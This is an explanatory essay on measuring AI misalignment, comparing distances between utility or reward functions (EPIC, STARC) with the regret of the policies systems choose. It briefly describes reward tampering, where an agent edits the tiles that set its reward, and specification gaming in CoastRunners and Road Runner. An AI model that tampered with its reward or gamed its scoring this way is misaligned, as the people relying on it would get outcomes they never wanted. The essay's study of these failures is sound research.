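# Measuring Misalignment: Gaps Between Utility Functions or the Results of Chosen Policies

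## The question and an example with 100 options

An AI system is misaligned with a person to the extent that it pursues something other than what the person wants. People who build and test these systems want to measure that extent so they can tell whether one training method works better than another, or whether a system is close enough to its user's wishes to act unsupervised. They can compare what the system values with what the person values, or they can let the system act on its values and measure how much the person loses as a result. A system that scores well on one measure will often score well on the other, but in some simple cases the two measures rank a pair of systems in opposite orders.

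To explain why, we need a few definitions from decision theory and reinforcement learning. Decision theory is the study of how an agent with given beliefs and desires should choose. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward.

### Utility, policy and regret

A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent likes better. Most choices have uncertain results, so the agent needs a way to value a gamble. Expected utility does this: multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the products. For outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

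EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

A 30% chance of an outcome worth 10, with an outcome worth 0 otherwise, has an expected utility of 3.

A utility function can describe a person's choices even if the person never thinks of such numbers. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains these conditions. First, the person can compare any two gambles. Second, their preferences never run in a circle. Third, for any option ranked between a better and a worse one, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as that option. Fourth, mixing the same third prospect into two gambles, in the same proportion, does not reverse the preference between them. Many people violate the fourth condition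 in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about lottery tickets, so assigning a person a utility function is an idealisation. Every measure of misalignment discussed here depends on that idealisation.

An AI system usually makes many decisions in a row, and each one changes the situation for the next. The standard model of this is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states of the world, a set of actions, and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks the rewards that come later. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps from now counts as 8.1. The return of a run is the sum of its discounted rewards, R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …. The reward function and discount factor therefore define a utility function over whole runs, in which the utility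 of a run is its return.

A policy is a rule that says what the agent does in each situation. J(π) is the expected return of a policy π, in the notation of *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), a paper on measuring the distance between reward functions. An optimal policy is one with the highest J that the environment allows, and there may be several.

Regret is the person's expected utility from the best available policy minus their expected utility from the policy chosen. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) apply this to a reward function that a machine has learned from human data. They take one policy that is optimal for the true reward function and one that is optimal for the learned function, score both with the true function, and subtract the second score from the first. The learned function affects regret only by determining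 which policy the machine picks. Regret is never negative, and it is zero whenever the machine's policy is as good for the person as the best available one.

### Why raw differences between utilities mean nothing

A person's preferences fit many utility functions equally well, so subtracting one utility function from another, outcome by outcome, is not a valid way to compare them.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. Any three numbers in the same order could represent that ranking. To measure how far apart the options are in utility, we can ask what chance of Cardiff would make a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam exactly as good as a sure trip to Bangkok. If the answer is three in four, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. If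 Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok is 0.75. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok is 4. Each number on the second scale is four times the matching number on the first, plus one, and both scales describe the same person.

Multiplying a utility function by a positive number a and adding a constant b is called a positive affine transformation, and it never changes a choice. Because probabilities add up to 1, the expected utility of every gamble goes from EU to a·EU + b, so the gambles keep the same ranking. Conversely, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that if two utility functions represent the same preferences over gambles, a positive affine transformation turns one into the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares this to measuring the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit, which have different zeros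 and different-sized degrees.

The same freedom applies to rewards. Adding a constant c to the reward at every step of an endless run adds c/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy alike, and the ranking of policies stays put. (Reward functions have some further freedom too, because certain changes in when reward arrives also leave every optimal policy optimal.)

So the zero point and the unit of a utility function are conventions, and they can be set independently for each person. Two travellers might have identical preferences over the three cities and every possible lottery between them, including the three-in-four lottery, even though one would be delighted to visit Cardiff and the other just dislikes it less than the other two cities. Without some further assumption, there is no answer to whether Cardiff is worth more to one traveller than to the other, and subtracting their utilities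 does not provide one. The same problem arises when comparing a person's utilities with a machine's.

Skalse and colleagues point out that the straight-line distance between two reward functions, the square root of the summed squared differences, may not reflect how differently they rank policies. Multiplying a reward function by a large enough positive constant moves it arbitrarily far from the original, but the two still rank all policies identically. Multiplying it by a tiny positive number, and separately by the negative of that number, produces two functions that are arbitrarily close together but rank all policies in opposite orders.

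A ratio of differences stays the same when the scale changes, so Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on either set of numbers. Any usable measure of misalignment has to be based on such quantities. Regret is measured in the person's arbitrary unit, but dividing it by the gap between the person's best and worst available results removes the unit and gives normalised regret, which runs from 0 to 1. Correlation also doesn't depend on the scale or zero point of either function.

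### The near system and the far system

The example that follows comes from no published source, and anyone with a spreadsheet can check its arithmetic.

A person will end up with one of 100 options. They value option 1 at 1, option 2 at 2, and so on up to option 100 at 100. Nothing is uncertain, so a policy is just the choice of an option, and its expected utility is the utility of that option. The person can hand the choice to either of two AI systems. Each system knows what every option involves and always picks the one it values most, so no loss comes from incompetence.

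The near system gives every option the same value as the person does, except option 1, which it values at 101. The far system values option 100 at 100, as the person does, but values each option i from 1 to 99 at 100 − i, so it ranks those 99 options in the reverse of the person's order.

| Option | Person | Near system | Far system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 101 | 99 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 98 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
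| 99 | 99 | 99 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Subtracting the raw numbers can give a large difference even when a system has the same preferences as the person. The result seems sensible for the near and far systems, whose utilities differ from the person's by 1 and 49 on average. But a third system could have exactly the person's preferences and have its utilities written on the scale 4u + 1. Its utilities would differ from the person's by 152.5 on average, about three times as much as the far system's, although it would make every choice the person would make.

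Correlation avoids this. The person's utilities have a mean of 50.5 and a variance of 833.25. The near system's utilities are the whole numbers from 2 to 101, so they have a mean of 51.5 and the same variance. The covariance, which is the average product of the two utilities minus the product of their means, is 3,384.5 − 2,600.75 = 783.75. Dividing this by the common variance gives a correlation of 95/101, or +0.941.

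The far system's utilities are the whole numbers from 1 to 100 in a different order, so their mean and variance match the person's. The covariance is 1,766.5 − 2,550.25 = −783.75, and the correlation is −0.941. The near system's correlation is the same size because the far system's utilities, listed from option 100 down to option 1, are the near system's utilities from option 1 up to option 100, each reduced by one.

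Gleave and colleagues convert a correlation ρ into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). This Pearson distance is 0 for functions that agree perfectly apart from scale and zero point, and 1 for functions that are perfectly opposed. With every option weighted equally, the distance from the person is √(3/101) = 0.172 for the near system and √(98/101) = 0.985 for the far system. By this measure, the near system matches the person fairly well and the far system is close to the worst possible.

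The near system values option 1 most, at 101, and chooses it. That is the worst option for the person, worth 1 to them when they could have had 100, so the regret is 99, the largest possible in this situation. The far system chooses option 100, as the person would have, so the regret is 0.

| | Near system | Far system |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the person's utilities | +0.941 | −0.941 |
| Pearson distance from the person | 0.172 | 0.985 |
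| Option chosen | 1 | 100 |
| Regret, out of a possible 99 | 99 | 0 |
| Normalised regret | 1 | 0 |

The result doesn't depend on there being 100 options. If there are n options and the near system makes the same single error, ranking the person's worst option just above their best, the correlation is (n − 5)/(n + 1). With 1,000 options, the correlation is 0.994 and the Pearson distance is 0.055, but the system still picks the worst option. A longer list makes the near system's utilities look closer to the person's without helping the person.

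The near system's one mistake is in the most damaging place available, but a system that maximises will find such a place if there is one. The same thing can happen in a decision process with only three states. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an example. The common state gives a reward of 0, and the agent takes a long time to leave it. The middle state gives a reward of −1 for each step spent there. The goal state gives a large reward M and then sends the agent back to the common state. The agent can reach the goal only through the middle state, and the person wants it to keep making the trip. Suppose the agent's reward function is right about the common state and the goal but gives the middle state M/20 instead of −1. A learning program could easily make this mistake after watching someone head for the middle state in order to reach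 the goal. If M is large and the common state is slow enough to leave, the agent does best by its own reward function if it stays in the middle state forever. By the person's reward function, it then earns −1 per step, which is the lowest average any policy in that environment can have.

Gleave and colleagues describe a smaller example similar to the far system. A user prefers A to B and B to C, but a machine has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The machine goes to A, so a tester who watches its behaviour sees nothing wrong. Gleave and colleagues count this as a false positive of the test, because the machine's values are wrong and it would choose C over B if A were out of reach.

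### Three views of what to measure

Which of the two systems is more misaligned with the person? Someone who has to delegate this one decision, with all 100 options available, should clearly use the far system. But it seems odd to call that system well aligned when it prefers option 1 to option 99 for the person. The near system would also serve the person perfectly in any decision where option 1 was unavailable. Researchers have based measures on three different answers to this question.

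On the first view, misalignment is the gap between the two utility functions, so the far system is much more misaligned. Everitt and Hutter (2018) define misalignment in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* as the expected difference between the agent's utility and the human's, once both are on a common scale. They average over the histories that the agent's own behaviour produces, so behaviour affects the result, but they are still averaging a difference in values.

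On the second view, misalignment is what the person loses when the system follows the policy it prefers. The near system is then almost as misaligned as possible, and the far system is not misaligned at all. Marklund and colleagues apply this view to their three-state agent, which they call severely misaligned because of the reward it ends up earning for the person.

The third view compares how the two parties rank all the policies open to them, including the many that neither would choose. *STARC* and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) both take this view. The second paper uses a distance that is close to 0 when two reward functions put policies in nearly the same order and close to 1 when the orders are nearly opposite. For almost all pairs of reward functions, the distance is close to 0.5, which means their rankings are roughly unrelated.

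## The first view: measure the gap between the two utility functions

A system rarely makes only the decisions that people tested it on. Users give it new tasks, and options that existed during testing disappear. Good results on the old decisions may not carry over, but the system keeps the same utility function. In each new situation, that function and the available options together determine what a competent system will do. This is the main reason for comparing utility functions directly. A tester who did so would worry about the far system, which does well only while option 100 is available.

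### Subtracting one utility function from the other

Before Everitt and Hutter can subtract the agent's utility from the person's, they have to deal with a mismatch. The person's utility function, u, depends on what really happens in the world. The agent's utility function, a, depends only on the agent's history, which consists of the actions it has taken and the observations it has received. So they convert the person's utility into a function of histories:

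h(history) = E[u | history].

The converted utility of a history is the person's average utility over everything that could be going on, given that history. Suppose a cleaning robot has left a room and can't see back inside. Given all it has done and observed, the room is clean with probability 0.8. If a clean room is worth 10 to the person and a dirty one 0, the history's converted utility is 8.

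Their reason for converting is that alignment concerns whether the agent is trying to serve the person given what it knows. But the probabilities come from the true environment, not from the agent's beliefs. If the robot is wrongly certain that the room is clean, its mistake doesn't change h, but it can still affect the result by changing what the robot does.

Definition 1 in their report is then

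M = E|h − a|, averaged over the histories that policy π produces.

Here π is the policy the agent starts with. If the agent later damages or rewrites its own policy, the histories in which that happens count too. Everitt and Hutter shift and rescale both functions to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that arbitrary scales don't affect the result.

The definition comes with a guarantee, which they call Proposition 4. Write V(u) for the person's expected utility when the agent follows π, and V(a) for the agent's own expected utility. Then

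V(u) ≥ V(a) − M.

The proof uses the fact that averaging u within each history, and then over all histories, gives the same number as averaging u directly. So V(u) equals the expected value of h, and V(a) − V(u) equals the expected value of a − h. The average of a set of numbers is never larger than the average of their absolute values, so V(a) − V(u) is at most M. Rearranging gives the proposition.

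An agent that is good at getting what it wants, and wants nearly what the person wants, must therefore do nearly as well for the person as for itself. The inequality is strict whenever some history that could occur is worth more to the person than to the agent. Suppose two histories are equally likely, and the agent values one of them 1 more than the person does and the other 1 less. Then M is 1, but the two expected utilities are equal, so the person gets 1 more than the guaranteed minimum.

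Everitt and Hutter give a more practical case, an agent that is both unintelligent and misaligned but still does useful things. They thought most AI systems of 2018 were like this. Designers gave these systems rough reward functions that would have led to bad results if optimized to the extreme, but the systems were too limited to do that. For highly intelligent systems, Everitt and Hutter expected the person's utility to fall quickly as misalignment grew. The proposition doesn't establish this prediction. Swapping u and a in the proof gives V(u) ≤ V(a) + M, so a large M only means that the person's result could be far above or below the agent's.

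### Which cases to average over

The scale has a problem. Everitt and Hutter explicitly condition M on the agent following π, but they leave this condition out of their formulas for the mean and variance. If we add it there, the person's and the agent's expected utilities under π are both 0 by construction. The proposition then becomes 0 ≥ 0 − M, which is true of every agent, helpful or harmful.

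This scale is undefined in the 100-option example. Each system picks one option for certain, so its utility has zero variance and can't be rescaled to have a variance of 1.

We can solve this by computing the mean and variance over a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on the agent. We weight all 100 options equally, subtract each function's mean, and divide by the standard deviation, 28.87. We can then average the differences in two ways.

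| | Near system | Far system |
|---|---|---|
| Person's utility from the option chosen | −1.715 | 1.715 |
| System's own utility from it | 1.715 | 1.715 |
| Average difference, over the system's own choice | 3.430 | 0 |
| Average difference, over all 100 options | 0.069 | 1.697 |

The third row gives the quantity specified in Definition 1. It ranks the systems as regret does, with the near system badly misaligned and the far system not misaligned at all. (The guarantee is exact for the near system, since 1.715 − 3.430 = −1.715.) The fourth row averages the same differences over every option, which reverses the ranking.

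Someone who holds the first view because they worry about decisions the system hasn't faced yet should therefore average the gap over a fixed set of cases rather than over the agent's own behaviour.

Everitt and Hutter marked their report as superseded by a 2019 paper on reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that computes its reward. In the revised version of that paper, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) drop the numerical measure. They instead ask whether tampering is an instrumental goal for the agent, meaning that the agent can tamper and that tampering would raise the reward it observes.

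One of their examples is a small grid in which the agent should collect diamonds and leave rocks alone, but can step on tiles that set the reward for each. An ordinary reward-maximising agent makes both rewards positive and collects both objects. An agent that judges the future by its present reward function, and ignores how later changes to that function would affect its behaviour, leaves the tiles alone. This comparison helps a designer choose between kinds of agent, but it doesn't show which of two misaligned systems is further from what the person wants.

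### From average difference to correlation

Over a fixed distribution of cases, the average difference has a close tie to correlation. Let h and a both have mean 0 and variance 1 over that distribution. On this scale, their correlation ρ is just the average of their product, so

E[(h − a)²] = E[h²] + E[a²] − 2E[ha] = 2(1 − ρ).

The average squared difference is never less than the square of the average absolute difference, because subtracting the second from the first gives the variance of |h − a|, and a variance can't be negative. Therefore

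E|h − a| ≤ √(2(1 − ρ)),

which is twice the Pearson distance. Gleave and colleagues use both steps in their own proofs.

The far system's average difference of 1.697 is close to its limit of 1.970. The near system's average difference of 0.069 is well below its limit of 0.345, because squaring gives large errors extra weight and this system has one very large error and 99 tiny ones.

This result means a tester can use correlation instead of the raw average difference. A high correlation over a set of cases guarantees a small average difference over those cases, but it doesn't guarantee a small difference in any particular case, and a maximising system's choice may depend on only one.

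### EPIC: a distance between reward functions

Reward functions need more preparation before they can be compared, because two of them can give quite different rewards at each step and still reward the same behaviour over a whole run. Suppose a robot earns a reward for reaching its charger, and the designers use potential shaping to help it learn. They give every state s a number Φ(s), higher for states closer to the charger, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. The robot gets a bonus for moving closer and a penalty for moving away.

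Over a run, nearly all of these additions cancel. The first step adds γΦ(s₁), and the second step, discounted by γ, subtracts γΦ(s₁). The same happens at every later state. In an endless run with bounded Φ, only −Φ(s₀) is left. Since the policy has no influence on the starting state, every policy's expected return changes by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping is the only addition that is always safe in this way. Any other addition will replace the optimal policies with entirely different ones for some reward function and some environment.

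Gleave and colleagues wanted a distance that ignores shaping and scale and responds to everything else. They called it Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. (Skalse and colleagues later criticised it and proposed alternatives.) It starts by converting each reward function to a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here, a is an action, A is a random action, and S and S′ are random states drawn independently from the same distribution. The expression is the reward for a step, plus the discounted average reward for a random step out of the new state, minus the average reward for a random step out of the old state, minus a constant.

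To see that this removes shaping, let m be the average of Φ over the random states. Shaping R adds these amounts to the four terms, in order:

- γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)
- γ(γm − Φ(s′))
- −(γm − Φ(s))
- −γ(γm − m)

The shaping terms add up to 0, so the shaped and unshaped reward functions have the same standard form. The random steps in the formula may be impossible in the training environment. Gleave and colleagues allow this deliberately because those steps might be possible where the system is later used.

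The EPIC distance is the Pearson distance between the two standard forms, over a coverage distribution of steps that the tester chooses. It is 0 for any two reward functions that differ only by shaping and positive rescaling.

"Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions" tests EPIC on a simple task in which an agent accelerates left or right along a line to reach its middle. One reward function gave a reward of 1 whenever the agent was within 0.05 of the middle, and another was a shaped version of the first. EPIC put them less than 0.001 apart. A simpler method, correlating the two functions' total returns over many runs, put them 0.56 apart. It failed because the runs began in different places, so the −Φ(s₀) left over from shaping differed between runs.

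### What a small EPIC distance guarantees

The main theorem of Gleave and colleagues, Theorem 4.9, limits the person's regret when a machine follows the optimal policy for a learned reward function instead of the true one, R. With finitely many states and actions,

regret ≤ 16K · ‖R‖ · D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R‖ is the root mean square of the true reward over the coverage distribution. K measures how well that distribution covers what the two optimal policies do. It has to be large enough that no step, at any time, is more than K times as likely under either policy as it is in the coverage distribution.

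The factor of 16 comes from simple steps. Once both reward functions are in standard form and scaled to variance 1, the correlation result implies that they differ by at most 2D on average over the coverage distribution. When either policy is run, the average difference at each step is at most K times as large, or 2KD. Adding up the discounted steps shows that the returns the two functions assign to either policy differ by at most 2KD/(1 − γ).

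The learned function ranks the machine's policy at least as high as the truly optimal policy. So under the true reward, the optimal policy can beat the machine's policy by at most the amount the two functions differ on one policy plus the amount they differ on the other, which comes to 4KD/(1 − γ). Converting back to the original units multiplies this by at most 4‖R‖.

The theorem is useful in the limit, because the regret shrinks to 0 as the distance does. If the coverage distribution gives equal weight to every possible step, K is at most the number of states squared times the number of actions in any environment. The guarantee therefore extends to untested environments with the same states, actions and discount factor.

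The limit is often too large to be useful. We can treat the 100-option example as a process with one state, 100 actions and a discount factor of 0. K is 100, because each policy always picks an option with only a 1% share of the coverage distribution. The near system's EPIC distance is 0.172, so the theorem limits its regret to about 16,000, but the worst possible regret is 99. Using the exact standard deviation in place of 4‖R‖ lowers the limit to about 2,000. Even then, the correlation would have to be above about 0.99985 for the limit to rule anything out.

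In a process with 1,000 states and four actions, K could be as large as 4 million. K is needed because EPIC averages errors, and a limit on the single largest error would not require it.

For continuous environments, Gleave and colleagues also assume that rewards can't change abruptly between neighbouring steps. An optimal policy may spend all its time on a set of steps so thin that a continuous coverage distribution gives it zero probability. Without the assumption, changing the rewards on those steps could cause any amount of regret and leave the EPIC distance unchanged.

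The theorem also works in only one direction, since a small distance limits regret but a large distance doesn't imply any regret. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance between reward functions could imply regret in every environment. In their example, the environment moves to a random state at each step whatever the agent does. All policies then earn the same expected return, so regret is 0 however bad the learned reward function is. The far system is a less artificial example, with a distance of 0.985 and no regret.

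### The case against judging a reward function by its policy

Researchers usually check a learned reward function by training a policy on it and seeing what the policy does. Gleave and colleagues argue that this is slow and can make a good reward function look bad or a bad one look good.

To test speed, they compared five reward functions for the task on the line, making 25 comparisons. A rough version of EPIC took 17 seconds and gave 95% confidence intervals no wider than about 0.023. A more precise version took just under two hours. They estimated that training policies on the five functions, three times each, would take a little over four hours.

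Measuring the gap saves work only if testers have a true reward function to compare with, and outside benchmarks they rarely do. Gleave and colleagues suggest two ways around this. A benchmark's makers can put in the effort once to build a good approximation of the true reward. EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, so if the approximation is within 0.05 of the truth, any model's distance from the truth is at most 0.05 more than its distance from the approximation. Without such an approximation, testers can compare learned reward functions with each other and put more trust in a large cluster, on the grounds that several methods arrived at the same answer. The second idea seems weaker to me, because methods that learn from the same flawed data can share the same error.

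Training can also fail to find a good policy, and the tester who sees the resulting bad behaviour may blame a reward function that was accurate. The opposite mistake is a false positive, where an inaccurate reward function passes the test. This can happen with the earlier machine that agrees with the user about A but has B and C the wrong way round. If each party's first, second and third choices are given values of 2, 1 and 0, the correlation and the Pearson distance are both 0.5. Regret is 0 while A is available, but as large as it can be once A becomes unreachable.

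Gleave and colleagues built a similar case on a three-by-three grid, with two reward functions whose optimal policies are identical as long as every move succeeds. If the agent sometimes slips, one of the functions makes it worth taking a detour with a penalty of 1 to stay away from a cliff with a penalty of 4. A tester who watched policies only on the grid where the agent never slips would conclude that the functions were equivalent, but the EPIC distance between them is 0.27.

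Their largest experiment used a maze in which the agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They learned reward functions by four methods: regression on the true reward values, comparisons between pairs of short runs, and two versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour while training a policy to imitate the expert. They then trained new policies on each reward function, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved, and scored the policies by their returns under the true reward, where returns closer to 0 are better.

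| Reward function | EPIC distance, random coverage | EPIC distance, mixed coverage | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial, states only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
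| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Among the four learned functions, small distances went with good returns and large distances with bad returns, even in the maze that wasn't used for learning. Four functions in two clearly separate groups are not much evidence for a general rule, but distance and regret also moved together at intermediate points during learning.

The table also contains an example of failed training. In the changed maze, policies trained on the true reward did worse than policies trained on the reward learned from comparisons, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. No policy can score higher on the true reward than the best policy for that reward, so training on the true reward must have failed to find the best policy. A tester who looked only at returns would have ranked the learned reward above the true one.

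The adversarial methods could lead to the opposite mistake. The imitating policies produced during learning scored −5.4 and −5.1 in the original maze, about as well as policies trained on the true reward. Anyone judging the reward functions by those policies would have approved both, but new policies trained on the same functions did terribly.

Gleave and colleagues designed the last function in the table, Mirage, to make their own method fail. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. Much like the near system, it has one error in a very damaging place. An agent moving at random seldom gets there, so with random coverage Mirage measured closer to the true reward than any of the learned functions. With coverage from an expert's runs, its distance was 0.00005. Only a mixture of random and expert movement,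 which often got around the wall and then strayed from the goal, revealed the problem.

This is why they recommend broad coverage of plausible steps. They also point out that any test that treats a reward function as a black box, including training a policy on it, gives information only about the steps it visits. That is true, but training visits different steps than a fixed sample does, because a learning program searches for high reward. The policies trained on Mirage scored about −30, so training exposed an error that random sampling had almost entirely missed.

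## The second view: measure what the chosen policies lose

Everitt and Hutter's report defines misalignment as the average difference between the two parties' utilities over the histories that a policy π produces. The report won first prize in a 2018 competition for work on AI alignment. A reader who commented on the prize announcement on the online forum LessWrong (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2018) wasn't convinced by this definition. The reader wrote that what matters is "the difference in true utility between policies that are chosen".

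Someone who hands a decision to an AI system bears the consequences, whatever the system's utilities are. The reader supported this point with two cases in which the definition seems to give the wrong answer.

### Two counterexamples

In the first case, the person and the system have the same best policy, but their utilities have different standard deviations. For example, the system's utility could be 4u + 1, where u is the person's utility. The gap between the functions is then positive even though the system does exactly what the person wants.

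The June 2018 version of the report handles this example by rescaling to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which makes 4u + 1 identical to u. The rescaling may have been a response to the reader, because Everitt had replied that an updated draft would follow within weeks, and the June version also includes a footnote correction the reader had suggested.

Rescaling removes the gap between two utility functions only if one is a rescaled copy of the other. Suppose the best policy for both the person and the system leads to one of three equally likely histories, and every other policy is much worse for both. The person values the three histories at 1, 2 and 3, and the system values them at 2, 1 and 3. The two functions already have the same mean and variance, and the average gap after rescaling is 0.82. Yet the person loses nothing, because the system chooses the policy that is also best for the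 person.

In the second case, the gap is zero for policy π, but π isn't the policy the system prefers most. Rescaling doesn't help here. Suppose the near system starts with a policy of picking at random from options 2 to 100. It values those options exactly as the person does, so its misalignment under this policy is zero. If it then switches to the policy it prefers most, it picks option 1, the worst option for the person.

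Everitt and Hutter have a partial answer, since they assume that an agent chooses whichever policy is best by its own utility function and beliefs. But the gap on that policy can be zero even when the person loses a lot. Suppose one policy leads to a result worth either 1 or 3 to both the person and the system, with equal probability. Another policy always leads to a result worth 10 to the person and 0 to the system. The system chooses the first policy, so the person gets 2 on average instead of 10. The gap is zero because the two disagree only about the policy that the system doesn't follow.

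Everitt and Hutter define an agent's true value as the person's expected utility when the agent follows its policy, and they recommend that designers give it close attention. Regret is how far this value falls below the best one available.

Two game-playing agents show why people look at results. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent was supposed to win the race but learned to circle the same targets for points, crashing into other boats as it went. In Road Runner, an agent learned to get killed at the end of the first level to avoid playing the harder second level. Anyone could have read the scoring rules of these games in advance, but the trouble became obvious only once an agent had searched for the highest-scoring policy.

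### Regret and its scale

Let J(π) be the person's expected utility under policy π. Of the policies available, let π* be the best for the person and π₋ the worst, and let π_AI be the one the system chooses. Then

regret = J(π*) − J(π_AI),

normalised regret = [J(π*) − J(π_AI)] / [J(π*) − J(π₋)].

This ratio doesn't depend on how we write down the person's utilities. Replace u with cu + d, where c is positive. Every J(π) becomes cJ(π) + d, and the best and worst policies stay the same. Then

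[cJ(π*) + d − cJ(π_AI) − d] / [cJ(π*) + d − cJ(π₋) − d] = c[J(π*) − J(π_AI)] / c[J(π*) − J(π₋)].

The d's cancel in each difference and the c's cancel in the ratio, as they do for any ratio of two differences in the person's expected utility. On the scale 4u + 1, for example, the near system picks the worst option, worth 5, when the best is worth 401, so its normalised regret is 396/396, or 1, as before.

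The system's own utilities matter only through π_AI. A positive affine transformation of them doesn't change π_AI, as long as the rule for breaking ties between the best policies doesn't depend on the utilities' scale. Potential shaping doesn't change π_AI either.

Regret doesn't require putting the person's utilities and the machine's on a common scale. The first view needs a convention for this, such as setting both variances to 1, and the answer can depend on the convention.

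### What to divide by

The worst available policy is only one possible benchmark. We could also divide regret by the difference between the best policy and a random choice, or between the best policy and what the person would have chosen without help.

Suppose the person in the 100-option example would have picked option 90 on their own, because they only had time to look at some of the list. Suppose also that a third system picks option 80.

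| Regret divided by | Size of divisor | Far system (picks 100) | Third system (picks 80) | Near system (picks 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | 99 | 0 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Best minus random choice | 49.5 | 0 | 0.40 | 2 |
| Best minus person's own choice | 10 | 0 | 2 | 9.9 |

Each row ranks the systems in the same order because every number in a row has the same divisor. But the rows give very different impressions of the third system. It looks fairly good compared with the worst option and clearly better than chance, yet the person would have done better without it. When the divisor is the best result minus the person's own, any value above 1 means that delegating left the person worse off.

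This last divisor is the most useful for deciding whether to delegate. But it requires an estimate of what the person would have done, which testers may not have, and it exaggerates small losses when the person is already good at the task. If the person would have picked option 99, a system that picks option 98 gets a score of 2 for a trivial loss, and if the person would have picked option 100, the score is undefined because the divisor is 0.

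Dividing by the full range avoids that, but then the score depends on options that nobody would choose. Suppose there is another option worth −9,900 to the person, which no system would choose either. The range grows to 10,000, and the near system's normalised regret falls from 1 to about 0.01, even though the system still picks option 1 and the person still loses 99.

A random baseline is less sensitive to one terrible option, but it depends on how we count options. If the menu contains 100 copies of option 1 under slightly different names, a random choice is worth about 26 instead of 50.5. The near system's score drops from 2 to 1.34, again with no change in what the person gets.

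### Averaging over tasks and people

The divisor can change the ranking of systems when we average over more than one task. Suppose two systems each do two tasks for the same person. The difference between the best and worst result is 10 in the first task and 100 in the second.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on task 1 (range 10) | 2 | 0 |
| Loss on task 2 (range 100) | 2 | 10 |
| Average loss | 2 | 5 |
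| Average normalised regret | 0.11 | 0.05 |

System A has the lower average loss, but system B has the lower average normalised regret. The rankings differ because dividing each loss by its range makes a unit lost on the first task count ten times as much as a unit lost on the second.

If one utility function covers both tasks, there's no good reason to normalise each task separately. The person has already said that more is at stake in the second task, and normalising discards this information. They should prefer system A. We can get a number without units by dividing the total loss by the sum of the ranges, which gives 4/110 for system A and 10/110 for system B.

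Normalising each task separately makes more sense when the tasks use unrelated scales, such as points in one and minutes in another. But taking the average then means assuming that going from worst to best matters equally in every task.

The same problem is harder to solve when a system works for several people. Averaging the normalised regrets of the two travellers with identical preferences treats a trip to Cardiff as equally important to both, which it may not be.

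A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for one person without being worse for another. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi shows that if all the people agree on how likely each policy is to lead to each outcome, any Pareto optimal policy maximises some fixed weighted sum of their utilities. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* extends the theorem to sequences of decisions. The theorem leaves the choice of weights open, and further axioms may not settle it either. *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* sets out basic axioms for combining utility functions and finds that many different methods satisfy all of them. It then adds further axioms, one of which requires a method to ignore any observation that makes no difference to the utilities.

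Anyone who reports an average regret over many users has therefore chosen how much each user counts, even if they took the plain mean.

### Alignment in two-player games

Game theorists usually describe two parties whose choices affect each other with a table that lists both players' payoffs for every combination of strategies. If the payoffs always add up to the same total, one player can gain only at the other's expense. If the players always get identical payoffs, they have no conflict. Most games are somewhere in between, and several people have proposed ways to measure where.

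Vanessa Kosoy, who won fourth prize in the same 2018 competition for other work, proposed a measure that is almost the same as normalised regret. To measure how well player B is aligned with player A, hold A's strategy fixed. Work out A's expected payoff from the strategy B actually plays, and the highest and lowest expected payoffs that B could have given A instead. Then

alignment of B with A = (actual − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

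This is 1 minus A's normalised regret, if we count B's strategies as the available policies.

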